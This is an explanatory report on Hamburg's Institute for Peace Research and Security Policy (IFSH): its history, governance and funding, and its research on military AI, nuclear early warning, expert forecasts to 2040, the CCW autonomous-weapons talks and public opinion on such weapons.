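# The Hamburg Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) and its work on military AI

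## The institute, its funding and its arms control programme

The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) studies the conditions of peace and security, with an emphasis on Europe, Russia and the United States. More than 70 people worked there in 2025, in research, teaching, policy advice and administration. It has three research areas: the European security order, peace and security within societies, and arms control and new technologies. Nearly all of its work on military AI comes from the arms control area, where most of the researchers study nuclear and conventional weapons.

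The German city-state of Hamburg founded the institute on 11 June 1971. Two years earlier, Federal President Gustav Heinemann had called for peace research to become an established discipline. According to IFSH's short institutional history, *How We Became What We Are*, the philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was the main advocate of an institute in Hamburg. Its first director, Wolf Graf von Baudissin, was an unusual choice because he was a retired general who had helped build up the Bundeswehr, West Germany's armed forces, in the 1950s. He thought it unrealistic to expect research to abolish conflict, and wanted it to find ways of resolving conflicts with as little force as possible. The institute still has a Bundeswehr liaison officer, currently Lieutenant Colonel Thilo Geiger, who teaches there, explains military matters to its researchers and publishes on hybrid warfare.

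Egon Bahr, a former federal minister and one of the main advocates of détente with the Eastern bloc, succeeded Baudissin as director in 1984 and stayed for ten years. During that period, IFSH researchers helped develop "common security", the idea that rival states can be secure only if they cooperate with each other. It later became a core principle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). After Bahr, IFSH lists Dieter Lutz (1994 to 2003), Michael Brzoska (2006 to 2016) and several acting directors. Ursula Schröder has led the institute since October 2017.

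### Legal form and governance

IFSH is a foundation under civil law and a legal person in its own right, not a department of the University of Hamburg. Its ties to the university come from its charter, *Satzung der Stiftung „Institut für Friedensforschung und Sicherheitspolitik an der Universität Hamburg“* (2024). The university's president has a seat on the supervisory board (the Kuratorium), and the university names four more of its seven to ten members. The foundation is supposed to appoint its scientific director jointly with the university. If the foundation dissolves, its assets go to the city, which must spend them on charitable purposes of the university.

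IFSH has run a master's programme in peace and security studies with the university and a group of partner institutions since 2002. The programme had 63 students in autumn 2025, and more than 300 people apply each year.

Hamburg's state government has more control over IFSH than the Federal Foreign Office, the institute's second-largest funder. The head of Hamburg's science ministry chairs the supervisory board by right and may send a permanent deputy. IFSH's *Governance and Structure* lists State Councillor Eva Gümbel as the current chair. The board approves the annual budget and the research plan, but it cannot make budget decisions with major financial consequences if the ministry votes against them. The ministry also formally appoints the director, on the board's proposal, and audits the accounts. A scientific advisory board of five to eight outside academics comments on the research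 plan and evaluates the institute's work when the supervisory board asks. Two of its members should come from the University of Hamburg. The Foreign Office has no seat on either board.

### Where the money comes from

*Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), IFSH's entry in the federal parliament's lobby register, lists three public grants for 2025, totalling just under €5.1 million. Hamburg gave about €3.15 million (62%) in institutional funding, the Foreign Office about €1.76 million (35%) for several projects, and the federal research ministry about €0.16 million (3%). The institute received no donations that year.

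Carsten Wode, the managing director, gave a larger budget figure of around €7 million a year in an interview in IFSH's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025*. He said just under two thirds comes from Hamburg and just over 35% from grants the institute has to apply for. The gap of roughly €1.9 million between his figure and the register's probably has two causes. Wode was speaking in early 2026, after Hamburg had raised its contribution "significantly", while the register covers 2025. The register also lists only those three grants and leaves out project money from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. If his percentages apply to the €7 million, Hamburg now pays about €4.5 million, some €1.4 million more than the register shows, and the smaller funders account for most of the remaining half million. These estimates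 rely on rounded numbers, but the two sets of figures are compatible.

Hamburg's increase is meant to help IFSH join the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes that the federal government and the states finance jointly. In autumn 2025 the state parliament resolved, with the votes of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Christian Democrats, that the state government should support an application by the institute. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, a frequent partner of IFSH, is already a member. Admission would give IFSH permanent federal money in place of some of the project grants it now has to win again every few years. In February 2026 Schröder said that the application was still ahead and that many parts of the institute were being restructured. In November 2026 the institute's website still listed Hamburg's science ministry as its only sponsor.

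### The arms control programme

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, including transparency and verification measures that let each side check what the other is doing. The classic examples are treaties that cap the number of nuclear warheads. They usually aim for strategic stability, in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. Stability depends partly on this system, because a government that fears losing it in the first minutes of a war has a reason to launch its nuclear weapons early.

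Newer technologies add weapons that are harder to count. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Proposals to regulate such systems usually require human control, meaning that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force. States disagree about how much is enough.

IFSH had worked on these subjects for decades and had had a working group on arms control and "risk technologies" since 2003. This work expanded with the research and transfer project "Arms Control and Emerging Technologies", which the institute opened on 21 May 2019 in Hamburg's city hall, with Foreign Minister Heiko Maas as a speaker. The Foreign Office provided €4 million (IFSH, 2020), or about €1 million a year over the four-year first phase. The project's stated goal was to find out how Germany could make cooperative approaches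 to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament more effective.

The IFSH project's web page, *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*, describes four modules: social science research, natural science research, transfer (the German term for passing results on to politicians and the public) and cross-project work. The combination of the first two is fairly rare. For example, a physicist in the programme can calculate what area a missile defence battery could protect, while a political scientist studies why a government bought it. The transfer module includes the Berlin office, which briefs members of parliament and ministry staff. It opened in September 2019 and was the institute's first office outside Hamburg.

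IFSH's project flyer *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* lists 302 publications, 69 events organised, 340 lectures and talks, 444 interviews and 204 "interactions with policy- and decision-makers" for 2019 to 2022. Over those years the team had 42 researchers and support staff, two thirds of them under 35 and a third of them not German. These numbers show a busy programme with a strong public focus, since the researchers gave more interviews than they wrote publications. They are of little use for judging quality, because the flyer does not separate journal articles from commentaries, and they do not show whether any of the 204 interactions changed a decision. A "high-ranking panel" evaluated the project favourably, though the flyer gives neither its members nor its criteria. The Foreign Office then renewed the grant from January 2023 to the end of 2026.

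It is not publicly clear whether the programme will be funded after its second phase ends in December 2026. In late November 2026, the project page listed a team of thirteen and two funding phases, with no third. Some Foreign Office funding for the institute will continue beyond 2026. In March 2025 the ministry granted a two-year extension to a separate project, Challenges to Deep Cuts, in which German, Russian and American experts work together on nuclear arms control. The ministry also separately funds the institute's research group on international cybersecurity. A funding gap after 2026 would therefore spare parts of the research area, but it would affect the main research team and the Berlin office, whose core staff of three belongs to the programme.

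### Kühn's case for patience

Ulrich Kühn, a political scientist who heads the research area, set out the thinking behind the programme in an interview in its first year. In *Non-Proliferation and Emerging Technologies*, Kühn (2019) argued that policymakers wrongly believe they are too late to regulate new dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. "Sometimes political processes simply take time," he said, citing as evidence the more than 40 years states needed to arrive at the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports of missiles and their components.

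He was also sceptical of the "hype" surrounding emerging technologies and said nobody yet knew how they would affect arms control. Machine learning might become the basis for fully autonomous weapons and change how people think about and conduct war, while hypersonic glide vehicles might fill only a niche in military planning. He focused on how to steer such technologies cooperatively and hoped for a "Hamburg School" of thought on the subject.

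Kühn's missile example supports a narrower claim than the one he drew from it. It shows that late regulation is possible, but missile technology spread for four decades before suppliers agreed on rules, and those rules cover exports but leave states free to build their own missiles. Missiles also need engines, guidance systems and test ranges, which export control officials can look for, whereas software is far easier to copy. Kühn also cited AI as a technology that had stagnated for decades, which was fair as history but a poor guide to the next seven years. His warning against fatalism holds up best, because a government that assumes it has missed its chance to regulate will not try.

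### How much of the work is about AI

In 2019 Kühn said the new money would allow the institute to take up autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI. In 2025 these topics were a small part of its work. The arms control chapter of the annual report for 2025 opens with the failure of Russia and the United States to extend New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, and then covers nuclear testing, new Russian missiles and the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. The main subject of the year was nuclear and conventional deterrence. The results IFSH singles out from the Foreign Office programme concern Chinese think tanks, public support for arms control in NATO countries, justice between generations, the use of cosmic-ray particles in nuclear verification and the Arrow 3 missile defence system.

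Of the research area's ten projects in 2025, six deal with nuclear weapons, one with chemical and biological weapons, one with cybersecurity and one with dialogue between NATO and Russia. The tenth is the broad Foreign Office programme. None of the ten has AI in its title. One of the institute's 23 doctoral projects, by Anja Dahlmann, is about the regulation of autonomous weapon systems.

The share may have been somewhat lower than usual in 2025 because Dahlmann, who also heads the Berlin office, was on leave from March. In 2026, two of the about fifteen entries on the programme's news page were articles on autonomous weapons.

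In 2025, AI came up most often in the cybersecurity group's research on deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI. Mateusz Łabuz examined how the law defines deepfakes. In particular, he looked at how to interpret the definition in the European Union's AI Act according to its purpose, so that it works against fraud and political disinformation. He also studied deepfakes in political advertising, including synthetic avatars of politicians.

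### Foreign Office money and independent advice

The Foreign Office funds the arms control programme, which advises on policies the ministry is responsible for. This funding could compromise the advice. Researchers might choose topics that the ministry finds useful, or soften a criticism in a year when a renewal is due. Outright interference with findings is less likely. The programme's goal already suits the ministry, which has its own reasons to want cooperative arms control to work better, so a study concluding that Germany should give up on arms control would be awkward for the programme.

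The institute's reply is based first on its charter. The foundation's purpose includes free research and the publication of results, and it may spend its money only on that purpose. The supervisory board decides on the research plan after hearing the outside academics on the advisory board. IFSH has a guideline on good research practice, an ombudsperson who takes staff reports of breaches, and an ethics committee. In the lobby register, it states that it represents only its own interests and does not act for anyone else. Hamburg, which has no foreign ministry, provides most of its public money.

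Two of these safeguards, the ombudsperson and the ethics committee, are not designed to notice when a team has drifted towards its sponsor's preferences. The ombudsperson deals with misconduct such as invented data, and the committee with matters such as the treatment of interviewees. The charter binds the management to the conditions that funders attach to their grants, so much depends on the terms of the grant agreements. Hamburg's large share of the funding protects the institute as a whole more than the arms control team. IFSH would survive the loss of the Foreign Office grant, but many of the people who write about arms control might lose their jobs.

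The published work is better evidence of the programme's independence than the rules are, and some of it criticises German policy. Kühn has written on "The Unintended Consequences of German Deterrence" and on the "growing costs of German status quo policies" in relying on American nuclear protection, and the programme advertises both. Franziska Stärk, another member of the team, is using the Foreign Office's own archives to examine how officials handled Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle's failed attempt in 2009 and 2010 to have American nuclear weapons withdrawn from Germany. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, pays for that study. Foreign Office money therefore does not rule out criticism of German policy, and other funders are available for subjects close to the ministry itself. The funding may still influence which questions researchers choose, but this is hard to detect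 from outside because there is no record of the studies nobody proposed.

### Russia's "undesirable" listing

On 30 October 2026 it became known that the Russian justice ministry had added IFSH to its register of "undesirable organisations", following a decision by the prosecutor general's office. The IFSH board explained in a statement on 4 November that Russian law forbids Russian citizens to take part in a listed organisation's activities, even outside Russia. A Russian national who works at the institute in Hamburg, or joins one of its activities in Germany, therefore risks administrative penalties and, under certain conditions, criminal ones.

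IFSH is one of several German institutions that Russia has targeted. In August 2026, n-tv reported in *Russland setzt Universität Bremen auf schwarze Liste* that Russia had repeatedly blacklisted German institutions, most recently the Research Centre for East European Studies at the University of Bremen. Drügemöller (2026) reported in *Russland gegen Bremer Forschungsinstitut* that the centre has gone to court, partly to obtain information about the case.

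The listing does considerable damage to IFSH, whose tradition since Bahr has been to talk to the other side. Nuclear arms control in Europe is hard to study, let alone advance, without Russian participants. The Deep Cuts commission has Russian members by design, and in 2025 another project brought Ukrainian, Russian and German participants together for two days to write about the consequences of the war and possible ways to live in peace. Russians in such groups now face a legal risk that IFSH cannot remove, and the risk is greatest for those who live in Russia or have to travel there. In early November the board was still examining what the listing meant for the institute's existing partnerships, and gave the highest priority to protecting the people affected.

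## Technology studies and expert forecasts on military AI and nuclear risk

In October 2019, five months after the arms control programme opened, IFSH began a separate project on military software, led by Christian Alwardt and funded by the German Foundation for Peace Research. According to the project's web page, *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence as Game Changers?*, researchers had hardly investigated whether software was revolutionising warfare or what that would mean for security.

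The team defined a "game changer" as a coherent surge of technology that will revolutionise elements of warfare. The definition does not specify which elements would have to change or by how much, so no measurement could settle whether a technology qualifies. The team divided the work into two more manageable tasks. Sylvia Kühne (not Ulrich Kühn, who heads the research area) studied what governments expected of military AI, while Hendrik Erz studied what the software could do. Both published preliminary results in 2020, and neither claimed to have answered the question in the project's title.

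### What governments hoped for

In *Das Versprechen von Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("The Promise of Artificial Intelligence"), Kühne (2020) analysed 71 official documents and 93 press reports from 2014 to 2020 on the United States, China, Russia and Israel. She looked for the military abilities that officials hoped to gain from AI, whether or not the technology existed yet.

She found six overlapping arguments for military AI. Officials expected it to automate parts of command, improve soldiers' picture of the battlefield, warn of attacks earlier, keep soldiers out of danger, make supply more efficient, and allow people and machines to fight in mixed teams. Among the more modest hopes, the US Army wanted convoys in which driverless lorries follow a lorry with a driver, and the Israeli military wanted software that could watch hundreds of videos at once and flag suspicious activity. Wang Changqing,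 of China's state aerospace industry, went much further, saying in 2016 that commanders would be able to give future cruise missiles additional tasks in mid-flight.

Kühne also examined how officials justified the spending. They described AI as an inevitable disruption and cited their rivals' programmes as a reason to speed up their own. She saw signs of an arms spiral in this. Ulrich Kühn had warned in 2019 against the belief that it was too late to regulate new technologies. The officials she studied showed a similar fatalism about military AI, which gives governments a reason to build weapons before knowing whether they work.

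The evidence is much better for the United States than for the other three countries. Of the 71 official documents, 53 are American and only one, a civilian AI strategy, is Russian. For Russia's military plans, Kühne had to rely on press reports, many from the state news agency TASS. For China, she drew partly on American analysts and the Pentagon, both of which had their own reasons to take Chinese ambitions seriously. She acknowledged the imbalance and attributed it to language barriers, secrecy and differences in how armed forces deal with the public.

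### What the software could do in 2020

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Daten* ("Artificial Intelligence and Data"), Erz (2020) assessed the software using technical papers, industry documents and American military publications. He traced how data move through an armed force. A sensor collects the data, a computer on the drone or vehicle may process them, a radio or satellite link carries them to a command post, and larger computers there analyse and store them.

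The data link was the bottleneck in this path. A high-resolution camera could produce up to 30 megabytes of video a second, about 200 times more than the maximum of roughly 150 kilobytes a second that Link 16, the NATO data link then in use, could carry. Even ordinary compressed video, at about 5 megabytes a second, was some 30 times too much. Commercial satellites offered more capacity but less security. The alternative was to let the drone analyse its own images and send only the results, which required image recognition that could run on a small, low-power computer.

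Erz called such image-recognition programs "model-based classifiers" because he thought the usual term, "neural networks", was misleading. A classifier contains millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the program labels most of its example pictures correctly. Given a new picture, the trained program produces a list of possible labels with a probability for each.

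Erz thought the security debate had largely missed a problem with this list. Developers often reported "top-5" accuracy, the share of cases in which the right label is among the five most probable ones. At 93% top-5 accuracy, the right label is missing from the top five in 7% of cases, and in the other 93% it may not be ranked first. A second program that simply acts on the top label will therefore sometimes act on a mistake. Erz concluded that a person should check every result. His example explains the problem well but is a poor guide to error rates in war. A system that only has to tell tanks from lorries may do much better than 93%, and smoke or camouflage may make it do much worse.

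Attackers can also cause errors deliberately by preparing images that a classifier misreads. Erz described a drone that fails to recognise an air defence site and reports only the targets it recognises. Officers at the command post would then not know about the site, even if many cameras were flying over it.

The technology fell well short of several of the hopes Kühne had collected. American planners wanted to merge data from sensors across a whole force and reach decisions faster, but Erz found that systems from different manufacturers often could not exchange data. Older versions of the American naval combat system Aegis, for example, could not communicate with newer F-16 fighters. Classifiers also need large collections of labelled pictures. The best-known collection, ImageNet, contained only civilian objects, and Erz knew of no military equivalent. He thought that the first armed force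 to train a good model might react faster than its rivals, and that this prospect could start a digital arms race.

Erz saw several obstacles to arms control for software. It is easy to copy, needs no rare materials and has no fixed location. A state could even divide its data among several databases so that a treaty covered none of them individually. Verification is still possible in some cases. Erz cited two investigators who used computer forensics to show that the German spyware FinSpy had reached Turkey after export restrictions came into force. However, FinSpy was already in use against its targets, and inspectors would rarely get such access to a military's working software.

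Both reports predate the spread of large language models, and several of their judgements are now out of date. Kühne's sources treated "strong AI", systems with human-like ability across many tasks, as a distant prospect. General-purpose models now write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of the military footage that Erz found lacking, and some drones there use onboard image recognition to stay on a target after jamming cuts off the operator. Erz discussed Starlink as a project that might one day ease the bandwidth problem, and it has since carried much of Ukraine's military communication. His warnings about deception and about software that filters what commanders see still apply, and they matter more now that some drones carry image recognition software.

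### Thirty experts look ahead to 2040

Kühne had left open how military AI would affect stability between nuclear powers. To address that question, Favaro, Renic and Kühn of the arms control programme asked 30 experts in autumn 2021 to assess twelve technologies up to 2040 for *Negative Multiplicity* (2022). Four were uses of AI: in weapons, in cyber operations, in information warfare, and in the systems that gather intelligence, watch the battlefield and direct forces (C4ISR). The other eight were two uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy weapons such as lasers, physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology.

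The experts judged each technology's effect on arms race stability and crisis stability, which together make up strategic stability. They also judged its effect on humanitarian principles, the legal and moral limits on force, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The questions on arms races and crises dealt mainly with the nuclear rivalries between the United States and Russia and between the United States and China.

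For each technology, the experts first rated its maturity in the three countries on a nine-point scale for 2021, 2030 and 2040. They then answered 39 questions about its impact, with scores from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"). Most questions came in pairs, such as how far a technology could increase decision-making time in a crisis and how far it could reduce it. Experts could skip technologies they did not know well, and they explained their scores in written comments and four group discussions.

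The experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for military use in all three countries by 2040, and the overall effect to be negative. They rated AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare as harmful on all three counts. They considered information warfare the most worrying use of AI in a crisis, fearing that a sustained campaign could divide a government's own security staff over which information to believe while public pressure pushed leaders to act quickly. They also worried that AI in weapons could bring flawed targeting data, bias against certain ethnic groups or genders, and the loss of human control.

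AI for C4ISR was the exception. The experts thought it would strengthen both arms race stability and crisis stability and weaken only humanitarian principles. They argued that it could reduce the risk of accidental escalation in a crisis by giving commanders a clearer picture. However, its average positive and negative scores were so close that Favaro and colleagues described it as the most neutral of the twelve. They also pointed out that all the experts worked in Western Europe or North America, and that many of the effects the experts considered stabilising were advantages for the United States and its allies. Russian or Chinese experts might have scored the same advantages as threats.

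### Do the technologies make each other worse?

The title *Negative Multiplicity* refers to harmful effects that arrive at the same time and may reinforce each other. The experts' comments suggest how this could happen. One state might disable another's early-warning satellites, and AI-generated falsehoods might confuse the officials trying to find out why. Hypersonic missiles, whose targets and warheads are hard to identify in flight, could then approach the command centres. Each of these would be dangerous alone, but together they could persuade a government that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate.

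Favaro and colleagues supported the idea with a clustering algorithm called k-means, which groups technologies that have similar scores. The algorithm grouped AI for information warfare with anti-satellite, directed energy and hypersonic weapons, although it has almost nothing in common with them technically. They concluded that policymakers who look at one technology at a time will miss similar dangers in others.

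This is good advice, but the clustering supports it less than the paper suggests. The other four groups follow technical lines almost exactly: the three remaining uses of AI, the two of quantum technology, the two kinds of human enhancement, and synthetic biology on its own. The surprising result therefore rests on one group. More importantly, the experts scored each technology separately. Two technologies with similar scores may have similar effects, but this does not show that they worsen each other's effects. The evidence for interaction comes from the written comments and discussions, and the paper recommends scenario exercises to study it further.

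The questionnaire may also have tilted the results slightly towards harm. Seven of the 39 impact questions had no positive counterpart, and several of these asked about obvious harms, such as a disarming first strike or inhumane injuries to combatants. This could matter for AI for C4ISR, where positive and negative scores were evenly balanced, but it hardly matters for anti-satellite weapons, where the gap was wide.

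The survey is a good record of what a group of Western specialists worried about in late 2021, and why, but it cannot give the probability of a nuclear crisis. Experts rated the extent to which a technology *could* have an effect, so a high score may describe something severe but unlikely. The roughly 8,000 scores also came from far fewer experts, since each gave up to 48 scores per technology they assessed. That works out at about 14 experts per technology, or somewhat more if many skipped questions.

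The forecasts of maturity need similar caution. For almost every technology, the experts disagreed more about its present state than about its future one, although the future should be harder to judge. This is probably partly because the scale stops at nine, so scores bunch together as technologies approach the top. Favaro and colleagues suspected that their choice of 2040 as the end point had also influenced the answers. They conducted their survey a year before the release of ChatGPT, and cited earlier research which found that long-range military forecasts had been fairly accurate for physical technologies, less accurate for information technology, and poor for AI.

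### From a sensor to a nuclear decision

Early warning is the part of nuclear command and control where AI could make the most immediate difference. Kühne traced the concept to Cold War computer systems meant to recognise a nuclear attack while the missiles were still in the air. By the time of her study, the Pentagon hoped machine learning would detect signs of a mass missile raid faster than people could.

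Erz used a conventional case to show how a path from sensor to weapon can fail. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus A300 for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire. Erz, who stressed that many details were unclear, attributed the error to the ship's Aegis system. The US Navy's investigation found instead that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

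The sequence began with a radar contact, but nuclear early warning usually begins with a satellite that detects the heat of a missile launch, and radars pick up the missile later. Erz noted that infrared images contain a lot of noise compared with usable signal. AI could help by filtering out the noise and comparing data from several sensors, but it would have to learn from tests and simulations because no one has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. The shortage of training data that Erz described for ordinary military images is much worse here, and more drone footage doesn't reduce it.

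Next, a person or a machine had to identify the contact. On the Vincennes it was identified as an F-14, and that shaped how the crew understood everything that followed. A classifier would produce several possibilities with probabilities, but a display that showed only the most likely one would hide the uncertainty from the people relying on it. Even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If it examined 1,000 suspicious signals a year and mistook one in a thousand for an attack, it would raise one false alarm a year on average, whereas no nuclear attack has occurred since such systems came into use.

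Favaro and colleagues also asked whether technology would give leaders more or less time to deliberate, and they were right to consider both possibilities. Software that identifies a missile two minutes sooner gives a leader two more minutes to think, provided that nobody uses them to act sooner. In a document Kühne found, the US Army looked forward to moving command from "planning and judgment" to "reaction and autonomy". That may be an advantage on a conventional battlefield, but in nuclear command and control it would remove the pause in which people discover false alarms.

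Having a person check every result, as Erz proposes, would not have been enough on the Vincennes, because the crew themselves misread the data. A human check is useful only if the person has time, a separate source of information, and the freedom to disagree with the first report. AI could also reduce risk. On the Vincennes, a program that compared the crew's statements with the radar record could have warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing. In a nuclear crisis, similar software might show that only one type of sensor had reported an attack, or that the signal resembled an earlier false alarm.

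This is the strongest argument for the experts' favourable view of AI in C4ISR, but the category is too broad to support a general conclusion. Software that helps a state rule out a false alarm can calm a crisis. The same software may also help that state find and destroy a rival's mobile nuclear missile launchers, which can make a crisis worse by giving the rival a reason to use them early.

Favaro published a separate policy paper, *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, with the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London. According to IFSH's *New Policy Paper*, she distinguished between the types of nuclear risk that new technologies create instead of treating "emerging technologies" as a single danger. For early warning, this would mean judging a program that checks alarms separately from one that searches for targets, even if both run on the same model. She also looked for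 measures that would reduce nuclear risks while keeping the technologies' benefits.

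## Studies of the autonomous weapons negotiations and of public opinion

The experts in *Negative Multiplicity* feared that AI in weapons would weaken human control. Governments have discussed that problem in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on rules. In 2026 Anja Dahlmann of IFSH published an article on how these talks stagnated. She also published a survey experiment on public attitudes to autonomous weapons with Ondřej Rosendorf, another member of the arms control programme, and two colleagues in Prague. Both publications are relevant to an older argument by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer that the campaign against "killer robots" had chosen the wrong strategy.

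### How the CCW makes decisions

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from the early 1980s. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

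Boulanin writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the debate began in 2013 and that a group of governmental experts has led it since 2017. The underlying question from the start has been whether the weapons require new binding law.

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice one objection can stop a decision. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, explains that the great powers do not want restrictions on a strategic technology they are competing over. They lose little by blocking a decision, because every state remains free to build what it likes if the talks fail. The states that want a treaty get nothing until every objector gives way.

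Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that the forum also lacked a common purpose and deadlines, and that its inclusivity was under threat. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots described in *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* how the expert group lost direction in March 2022, in a year with only ten days of talks. It has also complained that some states use the rules of procedure to limit when observers may take part and what they may say.

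In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, published in Ethik und Militär, called the mandate "weak and without ambition". The group did produce a draft, the "rolling text". According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half the membership.

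### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, analyses the report. The CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what would follow.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little of this proposal remained by the end of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and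 a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

The treaty's supporters then made several concessions. They dropped the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for negotiations on an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

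Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account of the closed sessions are hearsay. The Associated Press confirms the outcome, but it cites activists for the claim that Russia and the United States blocked stronger language.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Her more hopeful reading has some support, since the previous mandate covered only *elements* of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But states have not yet decided whether it will be binding, and each keeps its veto. They also missed the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for launching negotiations.

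### Dahlmann and the stagnation of a norm

Dahlmann's article, *Contesting control: Mechanisms of norm stagnation in the CCW debate on autonomous weapon systems*, appeared in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* between the expert group's report and the review conference. IFSH dates it 20 September 2026 in its *Latest Publications*.

In the study of international relations, a norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. It can spread until nearly every state accepts it, or lose support and disappear. Stagnation suggests something in between, where states keep endorsing a norm without settling what it requires. Human control fits this description well. In HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), the political scientist Ingvild Bode concluded that an explicit commitment to human control had become a soft legal norm, one that appears in non-binding documents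 but has roots in binding law. The wording of her examples varies noticeably. The CCW expert group agreed on "human-machine interaction", an international call to action on military AI refers to "human oversight", and an American declaration calls for senior officials to oversee development and deployment "appropriately". A government can endorse all of these without accepting that a person must approve each target.

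Other observers' accounts of the talks show how a norm can stall in this way. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that the expert group agreed on the importance of human judgement and control but not on how to write them into the rolling text. States were also divided over whether the definition should cover only lethal weapons. Those who favoured that condition had begun to argue that only effects on people should matter, not effects on objects. Under such a definition, a drone that targets radar stations might fall outside the rules even if it used the same software as one that targets soldiers. Each added condition also gives delegations something else to settle before they reach the question of control.

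Weakening the draft's wording has a similar effect. Løvold writes that, under changes made during the November conference, a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary". A government that already considers its weapons lawful could sign such an instrument without changing anything.

Meanwhile, armed forces are setting their own standards. The AutoNorms research project, whose results appear on the EU research portal CORDIS, studied how states design weapons with autonomous functions, train people to use them and operate them. It found that these activities produce a weak form of human control, mostly out of public view. People have a smaller role in specific decisions to use force, and those involved come to see this as normal. If that is right, the practice that negotiators hope to regulate is becoming more entrenched during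 the two extra years of talks.

The vetoes do not fully explain the stagnation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments weigh the options for regulation more carefully than they show in the multilateral debate. The debate can therefore look like a choice between a treaty and no treaty, and states may overlook where they agree. Some of the stagnation could come from poor communication, which would be easier to fix than a conflict of interests.

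According to IFSH, Dahlmann ran the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons and advised the German parliament and government before she joined the institute, and Rosert is supervising her doctoral thesis on the development of norms. Her earlier work gives her an unusually good view of the negotiations, but it also means that she is studying a process in which she took part professionally. Because Rosert is her supervisor, her work is not a wholly independent check on Rosert's.

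Advocates of human control would do better to press for specific rules than to issue another declaration of support, which would achieve little. The rules would set out what an operator must know about the target and its surroundings, how large an area and how long a period one attack may cover, and who must be able to call it off.

### Public opinion in four countries

Campaigners often appeal to public unease about machines that kill. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (*International Studies Quarterly*, February 2026), examined how information affects these attitudes in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

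Earlier experiments had two weaknesses, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of the research from Peace Research Center Prague. Nearly all of them surveyed Americans, and many described attacks on terrorists, which may have artificially raised approval. The new experiment therefore varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Respondents in a survey experiment are randomly assigned a version to read, so a clear difference in average support between the groups can be attributed to the wording. The team also preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance so that they could not easily search for a convenient result afterwards.

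Information about targeting risks affected support in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. The latter result suggests that the terrorist scenarios in older research distorted American answers less than one might fear. People may still care whom a weapon is used against, since a few words about an opponent may be too weak to change anyone's mind, and a survey can miss a small effect.

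The similar reactions to risk matter more for the talks, since they make it less likely that governments' disagreements in Geneva stem from differences in how their citizens see the danger of mistakes. Brazil co-sponsored the proposal for negotiations in November, while the United States, by Løvold's account, worked to weaken it. The survey did not include Russia, whose objections shaped the final text.

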